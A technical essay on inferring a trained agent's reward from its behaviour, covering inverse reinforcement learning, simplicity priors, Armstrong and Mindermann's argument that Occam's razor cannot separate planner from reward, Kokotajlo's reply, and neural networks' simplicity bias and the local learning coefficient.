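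The penalties also depend on the units. If the analyst records reaching the coin as 2 instead of 1, a coin weight of 2.45 has the same effect as 4.9 did before. The L1 penalty now puts all the weight on the coin, and the L2 penalty gives the coin four fifths of the total effect, even though the agent hasn't changed.

A standard argument for an L1 penalty in this setting rests on sampling error, not on agents having sparse goals. Average counts from a finite sample are uncertain, so the observer may require the model to match them only within a tolerance. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that this is equivalent to adding an L1 penalty that is larger for features whose counts are less certain. In the corridor, a camera that sometimes missed the coin would therefore shift all the weight to the end cell. That could be statistically sound, but it would reflect the quality of the camera rather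 than the agent's goal.

### Rewards that change rarely or need few features

An observer who wants a simple reward has to select for simplicity in a separate step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents whose reward may change over time, such as an animal that explores, becomes thirsty, heads for water and then goes home. They assume a finite environment with known dynamics, a fixed number of steps, and an entropy-regularised agent. The rewards that fit the agent's policy are then the solutions of a set of linear equations. These rewards differ from one another only by shaping, but the potential can now vary from step to step. They search this set for the simplest reward under one of two definitions of simplicity.

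The first is the reward that changes least often. It can be found exactly in polynomial time, although finding the sparsest solution to a problem is usually hard. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending each stretch for as long as one constant reward can explain it, then marks a change and starts a new stretch. Shehab and colleagues prove that no reward consistent with the policy has fewer changes.

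The second is the reward that needs the fewest features, when the observer doesn't know the features in advance. If the rewards at successive steps form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Rank is hard to minimise, so the method instead minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values. This is a standard substitute, but it may not give the lowest rank.

The first method was tested on a 5-by-5 grid, with 50 steps and a reward that changed five times. It found all five changes when given either the exact policy or 8 million sampled trajectories. With 1 million trajectories it found 3.5 changes on average, and with 200,000 it found 1.1. It never found too many. With less data, more rewards are consistent with the observed behaviour, and the simplest of them is simpler than the true reward. An analyst who relies on a simplicity prior should therefore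 expect errors towards rewards that are too simple. An analyst who can read action probabilities directly from a network avoids the sampling problem, if the network is the kind of agent the method assumes.

For the second method, the researchers learned a reward from the exact policy in an open grid, then used it in grids with barriers or sticky cells. Its predictions were almost as good as those of the true reward. In the grid with barriers, the average log-likelihood of the correct behaviour was −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward and −1.324 for ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, which had the true features but could fit only a constant reward. This is evidence that a well-chosen prior can help when the dynamics change, although the researchers built the true reward from two features, so the prior was right by construction.

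Neither prior would choose between "reach the coin" and "reach the end cell". Both rewards stay constant over time and each needs one feature, so they tie on both measures. The rank method also recovers only the space that the features span, and infinitely many sets of features span the same space. The researchers aligned the recovered features with the real ones to compare them, which an analyst couldn't do without knowing the agent's real features.

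### Inferring a task as a logical formula

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia apply causal entropy to tasks that an agent either completes or fails. Their candidates are the sets of acceptable trajectories mentioned earlier, and each candidate gives a reward of 1 to trajectories in its set and 0 to all others. Completing the task is therefore the only feature, and its weight measures the agent's competence. For each candidate, they adjust the weight until the model succeeds as often as the demonstrations do, then compute the likelihood of the demonstrations. A naive calculation takes time exponential in the length of an episode, so they merge equivalent decisions into a diagram whose size grows linearly with that length.

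In one test, an agent in a gridworld had to reach a charging tile within ten steps, avoid lava, and dry off before charging if it got wet. The agent sometimes slipped, and one of the six demonstrations failed. The eight candidate tasks were no task at all, each of the three requirements alone, and every combination of them. The demonstrations' log-likelihood was 27 higher under the full task than under no task, and 15 higher under the runner-up, which omitted the lava requirement.

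The difference of 12 is about 17 bits, so a prior would change the ranking only if it penalised "avoid lava" by more than that. Here the behaviour mostly determines the ranking, because agents with and without that requirement would act differently in the same grid. The researchers largely ignored the choice of prior, but they consider a good one essential to avoid overfitting, especially with only one or two demonstrations.

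In the corridor, the same method would give the two goals a difference of 0 bits. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end cell" pick out the same set of training trajectories, so the method treats them as a single hypothesis. The paper notes that an abstract description such as "avoid lava" picks out a different set of trajectories when the world changes. To predict what the agent will do when the coin moves, the observer therefore has to put the prior on descriptions, not on the sets they pick out in training.

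### Feature lists and neural reward models

Choosing the features imposes a prior, because leaving a feature out fixes its weight at zero, and no amount of data can change that. Ziebart and colleagues described Pittsburgh's roads with 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Their model could represent a driver who avoided a street because of its potholes only as someone who disliked a certain type of road.

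More subtly, describing one object in more detail than another biases the result towards that object, because it effectively includes the same feature several times. Suppose the analyst adds "touching something yellow" and "touching something round" to the corridor's list, and only the coin is yellow or round. All four features then have equal counts in training, so an L2 penalty gives each a quarter of the weight. Three quarters of the weight therefore favours the coin, and the predicted chance of going left from cell 3 rises from 65% to 95%.

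*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) notes that the features in maximum-entropy IRL may be fixed in advance or learned by a neural network. The training rule hardly changes with a network, because the observer still adjusts the reward to make the demonstrations more likely. But Gleave and Toyer point out that the argument from matching feature counts doesn't apply once the reward is no longer linear in its parameters. That leaves maximum likelihood, which they say still appears to work well in practice.

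The tie between the coin and the end cell also remains, but it is harder to see because the analyst now has a network that may respond to the coin, the end wall or some mixture, instead of two weights whose sum is fixed. Which of these the network learns depends on chance and on its inductive biases. The agent is a different network, perhaps with different biases, so what the reward network learns is not direct evidence about the agent. As a first check, the analyst could train several reward networks with different designs and see whether they agree when the coin moves. Disagreement would show that the attribution depends on the reward network's design, but agreement could simply reflect a shared bias.

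A more flexible reward model can also make the inferred reward less informative about the agent's goals. If the model can represent the logarithm of any policy, IRL may return the reward described earlier that just restates the agent's behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that entropy-regularised IRL over such rewards is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. The analyst has to supply any restriction on the rewards that allows the method to do more than this.

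For any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward that fits it, so a successful fit is weak evidence that the agent has a goal at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the inferred reward is still well defined if the agent doesn't choose its actions in the way the model assumes, but it may not be the agent's own.

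## When the agent may not be a good planner

Every method so far assumes a fixed rule for how the agent turns reward into action, usually the Boltzmann rule. If the agent's competence is also unknown, the observer has to infer both the reward and the competence from the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann ask whether a simplicity prior over both is enough. They wrote about human preferences, but their main proofs apply to any policy.

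They call the link between reward and behaviour a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $p(R)$, and it accounts for all of the agent's skill, blind spots and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The observer in their setting already knows what the agent does in every state. If the agent were known to plan well, moving the coin could help decide between "reach the coin" and "reach the end cell". It can't help here, because every compatible pair matches the agent's behaviour in every layout.

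They first prove that, for any policy $\pi$ and any reward, some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. So "reach the end cell", "avoid the end cell" and "stay in cell 1" can all be the reward of an agent that always goes right.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and others (2017) about an assistant that knows nothing about the true reward. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is a reward under which it loses at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and any reward.

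### Three degenerate pairs for the corridor agent

The theorem is not very surprising, because it allows every planner. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple planners and rewards, which seems the natural remedy, fails. They construct three compatible planner-reward pairs that are short but give no useful information about what the agent wants. The table shows these pairs for the corridor agent, along with a sensible pair for comparison.

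| Pair | Planner | Reward for right | Reward for left | What a far-sighted planner would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns "always go right" for any reward | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Picks the largest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Go to cell 4, then shuttle between cells 3 and 4 for ever |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the smallest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Press left against the wall for ever |
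| Sensible | Maximises the discounted total | 1 on entering cell 5, otherwise 0 | 0 | Go straight to cell 5 |

All four pairs produce an agent that always goes right. The last column shows how a different planner behaves with each reward, and these behaviours differ. With a reward of 1 for every move right, for example, going straight to cell 5 is worth 3.44 because it ends the episode and stops further reward, while shuttling is worth 6.16.

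An observer who keeps the planner and the reward together can therefore predict the agent equally well with any of these pairs. The choice of pair matters when someone uses the reward without its planner. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes attributing goals to people to predict them from attributing preferences to people to satisfy them. A developer who asks what a trained agent would do with more time to search, or with better eyesight, also separates the reward from its planner, because the question keeps the reward and changes the planner.

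### Why a preference for short descriptions doesn't remove them

Let $K_L(p,R)$ be the length of the shortest program in the language $L$ that outputs the pair $(p,R)$. Given a program for any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward gives the policy $\pi$. A little more code turns $\pi$ into a planner $p_\pi$ that ignores its input, and adds the zero reward to form the indifferent pair. For the greedy pair, the extra code instead turns $\pi$ into a reward $R_\pi$, which is 1 for the action that $\pi$ would take and 0 for any other, and adds the greedy planner $p_g$. Negating both the planner and the reward in the greedy pair gives the third pair.

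Armstrong and Mindermann call a language $c$-reasonable if none of these conversions ever adds more than $c$ bits. Now apply them to the shortest compatible pair of all, $(p^*, R^*)$:

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \leq K_L(p^*, R^*) + c$$

The same bound holds for $(p_g, R_\pi)$ and $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$. No compatible pair is shorter than $(p^*, R^*)$, so all three degenerate pairs lie within $c$ bits of the minimum. If $c$ is 5, each has at least 1/32 of the prior weight of the shortest pair, and observing more behaviour will not lower that fraction.

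A fourth conversion negates both halves of any pair. Define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so the negated pair is compatible too, and its length differs from the original's by at most $c$. One pair describes an agent that skilfully seeks the end cell. The other describes an agent that dislikes the end cell and plans perfectly badly.

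These proofs assume that the language is reasonable. The assumption is mild for a small $c$, since picking the largest item from a list takes little more than a loop in most programming languages. However, "reasonable" has no formal definition beyond the choice of $c$.

In the corridor, the degenerate pairs are simpler than the sensible pair. "Always go right" is a single instruction, so the indifferent pair might take 5 bits. The end cell takes 4 bits in the position language, but if a planning algorithm takes another 12, the sensible pair needs 16 and has about 2,000 times less weight. This problem did not arise in the earlier calculations because every hypothesis used the same planner, so its length cancelled.

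### The part that remains a conjecture

The theorems leave open whether the sensible pair is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it isn't, at least for people, where "sensible" means agreeing with human judgements about what counts as a mistake. They argue for this qualitatively. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full account of those people would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, and within one person from one occasion to the next, so any account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Finally, people have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

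In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer objected to this step. The reviewer called the submitted version's assumption of extra complexity strong and unjustified, and pointed out that the constant in the theorems could be large. The reviewer later found the authors' explanation convincing and raised the paper's score. The final version labels the claim a conjecture.

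The proofs don't depend on the policy being human, so they apply unchanged to a trained agent. The arguments for the conjecture are mostly about human biases and human disagreements over them, so I don't expect them to transfer well to a small network that plays one game.

### Kokotajlo's reply

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain a sequence of events $E$ by splitting it into laws and initial conditions. That split also has degenerate versions, such as an empty starting state with the law "and then $E$ happens", or a starting state that already contains all of $E$, with laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly longer than the shortest way of generating $E$, because each can contain that shortest way and add a little to it. The laws of physics are complicated, and physicists have spent centuries looking for them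 without finishing. If these facts show that Occam's razor cannot find preferences, they should also show that it cannot find laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept.

His second objection is to the conjecture. The intended pair might be the shortest way to generate the policy $\pi$. If so, the most compact way to write out $\pi$ would be to write $p(R)$, so the degenerate pairs would have to contain the intended pair, and a search in order of length would reach the intended pair first. The paper's three arguments don't exclude this. A pair can be very complicated and contain information that the policy lacks, yet still be the shortest way to generate a complicated policy, because every program that generates a policy contains information that the policy lacks.

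This possibility is more plausible for capable agents than in the corridor example. In a maze with 1,000 states and four moves in each, a table of the policy needs 2,000 bits. If a 200-bit planning algorithm and a 6-bit goal reproduce the table exactly, and wrapping adds 10 bits, the intended pair takes 206 bits and a degenerate one takes 216. The intended pair then gets about 1,000 times the weight.

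Kokotajlo claimed that the paper offers only weak evidence against the intended pair being the shortest, though he did not believe that it is the shortest. Armstrong agreed that the first half of the argument has much stronger formal support than the second, but defended the second half by appealing to the agent's biases. From a sensible pair, we can compute how far the agent falls short of its own goal in each state. The degenerate pairs make this shortfall trivial, so the sensible pair must encode a complicated object in addition to the policy. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what is in dispute. If the shortest program for the policy works by running the sensible planner on the sensible reward, describing the biases takes almost no extra code.

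Kokotajlo is right about the logic. Armstrong conceded that there might be a simple way to derive the biases from the policy, and based his argument on the fact that nobody had found one.

Even if the shortest program contains a planner and a goal, it may not show which of the agent's odd choices are mistakes. Suppose the maze agent takes an unexpected turn in 20 of the 1,000 states. Listing those states and turns takes about 170 bits. The list could go into the planner, as mistakes, or into the reward, as small bonuses that make each turn worthwhile. The two versions are nearly the same length but differ on what a better planner should do in those 20 states.

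### Counterfactuals, minus signs and running time

Another participant replied that one can predict behaviour or physical events without splitting anything, but that the split matters for counterfactuals, where one part changes and the other stays fixed. Kokotajlo agreed and added that physicists want counterfactuals too. Under the law "and then $E$ happens", $E$ happens whatever the initial conditions are, so posting nuclear launch codes on the internet would have been harmless. Armstrong still thought the comparison failed. He argued that learning what happens in actual and counterfactual worlds corresponds to learning the policy. A physicist with unlimited data and reasoning power would then have nothing left to work out, but someone studying preferences would still have to decide how to divide the policy into a planner and a reward function.

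A further comment concerned a more practical difference. Researchers can narrow down a physical law using many observed starting states and their outcomes. With a person, they observe only one policy and never see the reward that produced it, so they can learn very little about the function that maps rewards to policies.

The negated pair produced a similar dispute. Armstrong held that the pair directly shows that simplicity can't separate a reward from its opposite. Kokotajlo thought this would count against Occam's razor everywhere, since one can always add two changes to a theory that cancel each other out. Armstrong replied that the razor does work elsewhere, so preferences must be different. The difference seems to be that people propose to take an inferred reward out of the theory and have a machine maximise it, so getting its sign wrong would matter. Physicists could swap the labels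 "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge and lose nothing, provided they rewrote the laws to match, because nobody uses the sign of a charge apart from those laws.

Both sides also considered penalising running time. Kokotajlo thought this more suitable for a finite mind, because a prior on length alone can favour a short program that simulates an entire universe until someone in it writes down the policy. He left open whether it would find the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann had already examined the measure due to Levin, which for a pair becomes

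$$Kt(p,R) = \min_{\alpha_p, \alpha_R}\left[\text{length}(\alpha_p) + \text{length}(\alpha_R) + \log_2 \text{time}(\alpha_p(\alpha_R))\right]$$

Here $\alpha_p$ and $\alpha_R$ are programs for the planner and the reward. The indifferent planner doesn't use the reward, so it runs about as fast as the policy and incurs no time penalty. The greedy planner has to check the reward of every action, and each check runs the policy once. With two possible actions, this doubles the time and adds a penalty of 1 bit; with 1,000, the penalty is about 10 bits. The paper removes this penalty by letting the planner read the reward's source code, find the policy inside it and run the policy once. Armstrong acknowledged in the exchange that this is an extra assumption, which the indifferent pair doesn't need.

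A time penalty could make matters worse for a trained agent. Searching ahead is slow, but a network may have learned to produce the results of a search quickly. The penalty would then raise the probability of the description "a policy with no goal" relative to "a planner with a goal" because training had gone well.

Other fixes have similar problems. Penalising only the reward's length favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and penalising only the planner's length favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to have similar lengths excludes all three degenerate pairs but still allows mixtures, such as a corridor planner that ignores the reward in cells 1 and 2 and follows it greedily in cells 3 and 4.

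### What changes for a trained network

A network's recorded training reward may not be the right $R$ to use when solving for its planner. The algorithm that used this reward to adjust the weights is different from the planner that the network learned. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) summarises Turner's argument that reward supplies the gradients that modify a network but does not ensure that the network will robustly optimise reward outside its training distribution.

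Taking the training reward as the agent's reward also means counting every failure to pursue it as incompetence. A corridor agent that goes right from cell 3 when the coin is in cell 2 may want the end cell, or it may want the coin and wrongly believe that it is in the last cell. The first explanation is goal misgeneralisation and the second is a failure of capability, but both are ways of splitting the same policy into a reward and a planner.

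Simplicity favours the explanation that the agent wants the end cell and plans without bias. In the position language, this takes 4 bits, while the alternative takes 6 bits for the coin and at least 4 more for the planner's mistaken belief about where it is. In the object language, the totals are 6 bits and at least 10. The result holds in both languages as long as an unbiased planner is the default and adds no bits. It depends less on the choice of language than the comparison of the two goals alone did, but it only shows which description is shorter. A developer could test whether the favoured explanation is true by correcting the agent's perception of the coin and seeing whether the agent then turned left, if there were a way to do that without also changing its goal.

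The weights may not contain a separate planner and reward for such a test to find. A traditional chess program keeps its search routine and its scoring function in separate pieces of code, so a programmer can read off the pair. Ordinary training doesn't require a network to have this separation. Kokotajlo expected that the simplest generator of human behaviour would have many components, and that people could disagree about which of them count as the reward. If a network is like that, a planner-reward pair can still be a good or bad guide to what happens when the agent changes, but it doesn't describe two parts of the network.

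Where the parts do exist, examining the agent's internals can help identify its reward when behaviour alone can't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win and expect him to because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, and Alice is rational under both. Her algorithm would show which is right, because if she wants the money, it calls when an estimate of her chances based on the cards is above half, and if she wants Bob to win, it calls when an estimate based on his behaviour is below half. This works only if the algorithm's variables mean what their names suggest. A network's variables have no names, so a claim about its internals needs experimental support.

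### Assumptions that restore an answer

The observer needs some assumption that behaviour alone cannot supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and argue that people must share some, since they often agree about one another's mistakes. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of bias would help a great deal. For a network, an analyst might label pushing against a wall as a mistake. But if the agent's reward really does penalise the other command, as in the swapped-controls example, that label leads the analyst away from the true reward.

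The most common assumption is that the agent was close to optimal in training. This assumption must cover the planner as well as the policy. Armstrong observed in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to make people fully rational. A reward function that is zero everywhere does this for any agent, because it makes every decision optimal. In a comment on *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, someone proposed assuming that human values are simple and that behaviour serves them well. The reply was that assuming simple values pushes the observer towards concluding that humans have no preferences.

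A comment on *Reward learning summary* offers a better version, which scores each planner by the average reward it would earn across randomly drawn simple reward functions and favours planners with high scores. To score well, a planner has to be good at pursuing goals in general. For instance, the corridor agent might start in cell 3, with its target equally likely to be cell 1, 2, 4 or 5. The agent earns 1 on reaching its target, and every planner goes right when indifferent.

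| Planner | Average discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Far-sighted | 0.95 |
| Greedy | 0.725 |
| Indifferent ("always go right") | 0.475 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 |

This ranks the planners in the order an analyst would want and eliminates the anti-greedy one. However, if a planner's weight is proportional to its score, the far-sighted planner gains only 1 bit on the indifferent one, but it was 11 bits behind in the earlier corridor calculation. To make up the difference, the weight would have to rise very steeply with the score, which amounts to assuming that the agent is competent.

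If that assumption is wrong, the observer mistakes the agent's errors for its goals. Random errors do limited damage because they tend to cancel over many observations. *bias in rationality is much worse than noise* argues that systematic errors are more dangerous. For example, an agent might want the coin but always overlook it when it has moved. With $\beta = 10$, each move right from cell 3 favours "reach the end cell" by about 6.5 to 1. After five equally informative layouts, the observer would put the odds at more than 10,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong goal.

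Another approach is to learn the planner instead of assuming it. Filan (2020) interviewed Rohin Shah about attempts to learn people's goals and their planning errors at the same time. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one attempt that starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. An observer can also learn the planner from tasks whose rewards are known, then assume that the agent uses the same planner on the task of interest.

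Known rewards provide the many inputs that were missing from the comparison with physics. If the agent behaves differently under different rewards, its planner cannot be indifferent, and its successes on the known tasks rule out the negated planner. A planner could still pursue every known reward competently and ignore all others, but its description would need an extra clause. A simplicity prior helps here because it penalises this arbitrary exception.

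With networks, it is hard to find tasks on which the learned reward is known. One could train corridor agents with the coin in random cells, so that "reach the end cell" no longer fits, and count how often they move right when the coin is behind them. Suppose they do so 5% of the time, and that an agent seeking the end cell would do so 95% of the time. If the original agent moves right with the coin behind it, that favours the end cell over the coin as its learned reward by 19 to 1.

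That figure depends on the original agent sharing the others' planner. We have reason to doubt that it does, because the coin was always in the same place during training, so the agent never had to look for it. If it would overlook a moved coin 60% of the time, the same move favours the end cell by only about 1.6 to 1.

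## What neural network training counts as simple

So far the observer has chosen the measure of simplicity. Training also selects, in a sense, among the many settings of a network's weights that would have earned the same reward. If it reliably ended at the setting with the simplest goal, a simplicity prior could also be used to predict which goals agents acquire. Researchers have tested related claims, mostly on networks that classify inputs rather than act. They found a real bias towards simplicity, but they measured the simplicity of a network's behaviour or weights, not of a reward.

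### Networks with random weights

One way to isolate the effect of a network's architecture is to skip training, fill the network with random weights and see what function it computes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, did this 100 million times with a small network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives one yes-or-no output. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so a string of 128 bits describes everything the network does, and there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such strings. Some functions came up many times, whereas if all were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice.

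They measured the complexity of each string with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which is related to file compression and roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string. Writing $\tilde K(f)$ for the complexity of a function $f$, they found that its probability stayed below a limit that falls exponentially:

$$P(f) \leq 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the network and the complexity measure, but not on the function. Their fitted values were about 0.38 and 0. A function of complexity 20 therefore has a probability of at most about 1 in 200, and one of complexity 100 at most about 1 in 275 billion. The paper describes the theory behind the bound as not yet fully rigorous, though the bound has held for many other systems.

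This is an upper limit on probability, so it shows that complex functions are rare but not that any particular simple function is common. A function of complexity 20 could have a probability of one in a trillion and still satisfy it. The theory does predict that a function drawn at random will usually lie close to the limit, but a simple function that the architecture rarely produces can still lie far below it, because it will rarely be drawn.

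The bound also doesn't imply that a random network will usually compute a simple function, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has probability $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, so every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found almost exactly this in a ten-layer network with the same seven inputs.

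They then weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution, which makes complex functions more common in one type of network. They estimated that even at the widest setting, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This preference was still too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, so random networks usually computed complex functions.

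Next they trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly. On simple targets, the version with the strong bias made far fewer errors than the other. But the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target. An analyst would expect the same kind of error from an agent that learned "go right" when its designer meant "reach the coin".

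### The corridor as a yes-or-no problem

The corridor has the same form. The agent can be in cells 1 to 4 and the coin in any of the other four cells, which makes 16 situations, each with a choice of left or right. Training covers the four situations with the coin in cell 5, and the agent goes right in all of them. Training doesn't determine the choice in the other 12, so $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ deterministic policies fit it perfectly.

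An agent that wants the end cell goes right in all 16 situations, while one that wants the coin goes left in the six where the coin is behind it. Written as a string, the first policy is 16 identical letters, which is as simple as a string can be, so a Lempel-Ziv measure favours it. The measure agrees with the position language here, but for a different reason, since it is based only on the output never changing and doesn't take cells or coins into account.

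It also can't distinguish "reach the end cell" from "always go right", because both produce the same string. A bias towards simple functions might therefore explain why the agent ignores a moved coin, but it would not show that the agent has a goal.

### Whether training resembles random sampling

Random weights are relevant to trained agents only if training finds each successful network roughly as often as random sampling would. Training normally uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Mingard and colleagues report that, to a first approximation, SGD finds each function as often as random sampling would if it kept only the networks that fit the training data.

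Experiments with larger images gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared networks trained by SGD with randomly sampled networks that fit the same data, and found that SGD had a clear bias of its own. Making the networks deeper hurt both kinds similarly, which suggests that this effect comes from the architecture, but only the trained networks improved significantly when made wider.

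Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that those experiments used at most 32 training examples, while experiments that favoured random sampling had used many more. They tested intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images on networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. Listing every such network is impossible, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics to estimate how many fit the training images at each level of test accuracy. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

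It is unclear which of these cases the corridor resembles, since the agent may train on millions of runs but never encounters a moved coin. Pakman and colleagues also point out that "generalising well" depends on which new cases one tests, so it isn't a property of the training data.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that real training probably doesn't sample from a Bayesian posterior. A suitably noisy version of gradient descent would eventually do so, but it would take unrealistically long, and ordinary SGD also gets the proportions wrong within a single low-loss region. They give more credence to the weaker claim that the chance of ending up in a particular low-loss region is proportional to its volume. These volumes can be tiny. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of drawing a network that behaves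 like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at 1 in 10^360,000,000.

### Changing the network changes the bias

If the architecture supplies much of the bias, changing the architecture should change which solution training finds. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this by changing only the activation function, the curve that each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. They defined the curve by about 50 freely adjustable points and searched for curves that made newly initialised networks generalise well after training.

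One experiment closely resembles the coin problem. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either was enough to predict the label. In the tests, only one of the two was informative. Networks with ReLU relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks trained on the same ambiguous images, but with an activation function optimised for the photographs, shifted towards using the photographs. This shift was partly temporary. With enough further training, the networks again relied mainly on the digit, which was the simpler feature.

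ReLU was close to the best activation function for classifying ordinary images. On several of 16 tabular datasets, such as credit records, networks that computed more complex functions predicted better, and networks with learned activation functions matched the decision trees that had outperformed ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples. On one image dataset, networks with equal complexity on this measure differed in accuracy, so the learned activation functions had changed something besides complexity.

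The choice of activation function thus affects what counts as simple, much as the choice of description language does. But the activation function is a fact about the agent, whereas an analyst chooses the language by judgement. An analyst who wants to know what training favours should therefore test the agent's own architecture, because a result from another network may not transfer.

### Volume and the local learning coefficient

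Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, turns the idea of volume into a formula. Take a solution $w^*$, meaning a setting of the weights from which no small change reduces the loss. Now consider the nearby settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so does their volume:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

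The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The number $m$ affects only a slowly varying correction, and $m = 1$ in the examples below. A lower LLC means more of the volume remains as the tolerance tightens.

Suppose a network has two weights, $x$ and $y$, and its best solution is at zero.

| Excess loss | LLC | Fall in volume when $\varepsilon$ shrinks 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
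| $x^2 + y^2$ | 1 | 100-fold |
| $x^2$ | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| $x^4$ | 1/4 | about 3-fold |

In the first row both weights matter, and in general $d$ weights that all matter in this ordinary way give an LLC of $d/2$. In the second row $y$ has no effect, so the LLC falls. The third row uses as many weights as the second, but small errors in $x$ do much less harm, so the LLC falls again. *Math for AI safety* (2026) therefore explains that "simpler" in this theory means a smaller learning coefficient, not fewer parameters.

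The volume matters because a Bayesian learner spreads its probability over all possible weights. After $n$ examples, the posterior multiplies the prior probability of each setting by $e^{-nL_n(w)}$, where $L_n(w)$ is its average loss. Near a solution, only settings with an excess loss of about $1/n$ or less keep much of their weight, and their volume is about $n^{-\lambda}$. The region as a whole therefore has a weight of about $e^{-nL_n(w^*)}\,n^{-\lambda}$. The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

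$$F_n \approx n L_n(w^*) + \lambda \log n$$

Solutions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability. The first term penalises errors and grows in proportion to the amount of data. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly, so the posterior can favour a simple but inaccurate solution when there is little data and a more accurate one when there is more. If two solutions have the same loss, their free energies differ only in the second term. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) says that the LLC then determines which of two algorithms the posterior favours.

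### A description language that comes with the network

The LLC also has an interpretation in bits. As in minimum description length, one can state a dataset by describing a trained network and then the data given its predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a code of this kind whose extra length, compared with a code based on the true source of the data, is

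$$\lambda \log n - (m-1)\log\log n + \text{a bounded term}$$

The code assigns short codewords to solutions that fill a large volume of weight space. A codeword that specifies a solution to an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ has length about $\log(1/V(\varepsilon))$, and the best accuracy for $n$ examples is about $1/n$. Substituting the volume formula gives the result above.

The network's architecture serves as the language for this code, so the observer doesn't have to choose one. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that the network can represent their true source exactly.

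Urdshals and colleagues then tested LLC estimates against how much rounding a model's weights can tolerate. A solution with a low LLC should tolerate more. They rounded the weights of Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to coarser and coarser grids until the loss rose by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of bits per weight that a model needed rose linearly with its estimated LLC, and a linear fit explained about 98% of the variation for the models shown in their main results.

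This is reassuring, because nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model. To estimate it, researchers start from the trained weights, apply noisy updates that also pull the weights back towards the start, and record how much the loss rises on average. The estimate depends on settings such as the strength of the pull, and Urdshals and colleagues warn that it probably differs from the true value. Agreement with rounding shows that the estimates track a real property of the models, but that property could still differ appreciably from the quantity in the theorem.

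### Robustness to errors

In the table above, the LLC fell when small errors in a weight did less harm. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the last two papers, argues from this that the posterior favours programs that correct their own errors, as well as short ones. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) develops the argument for Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, by letting the machine occasionally misread its own program.

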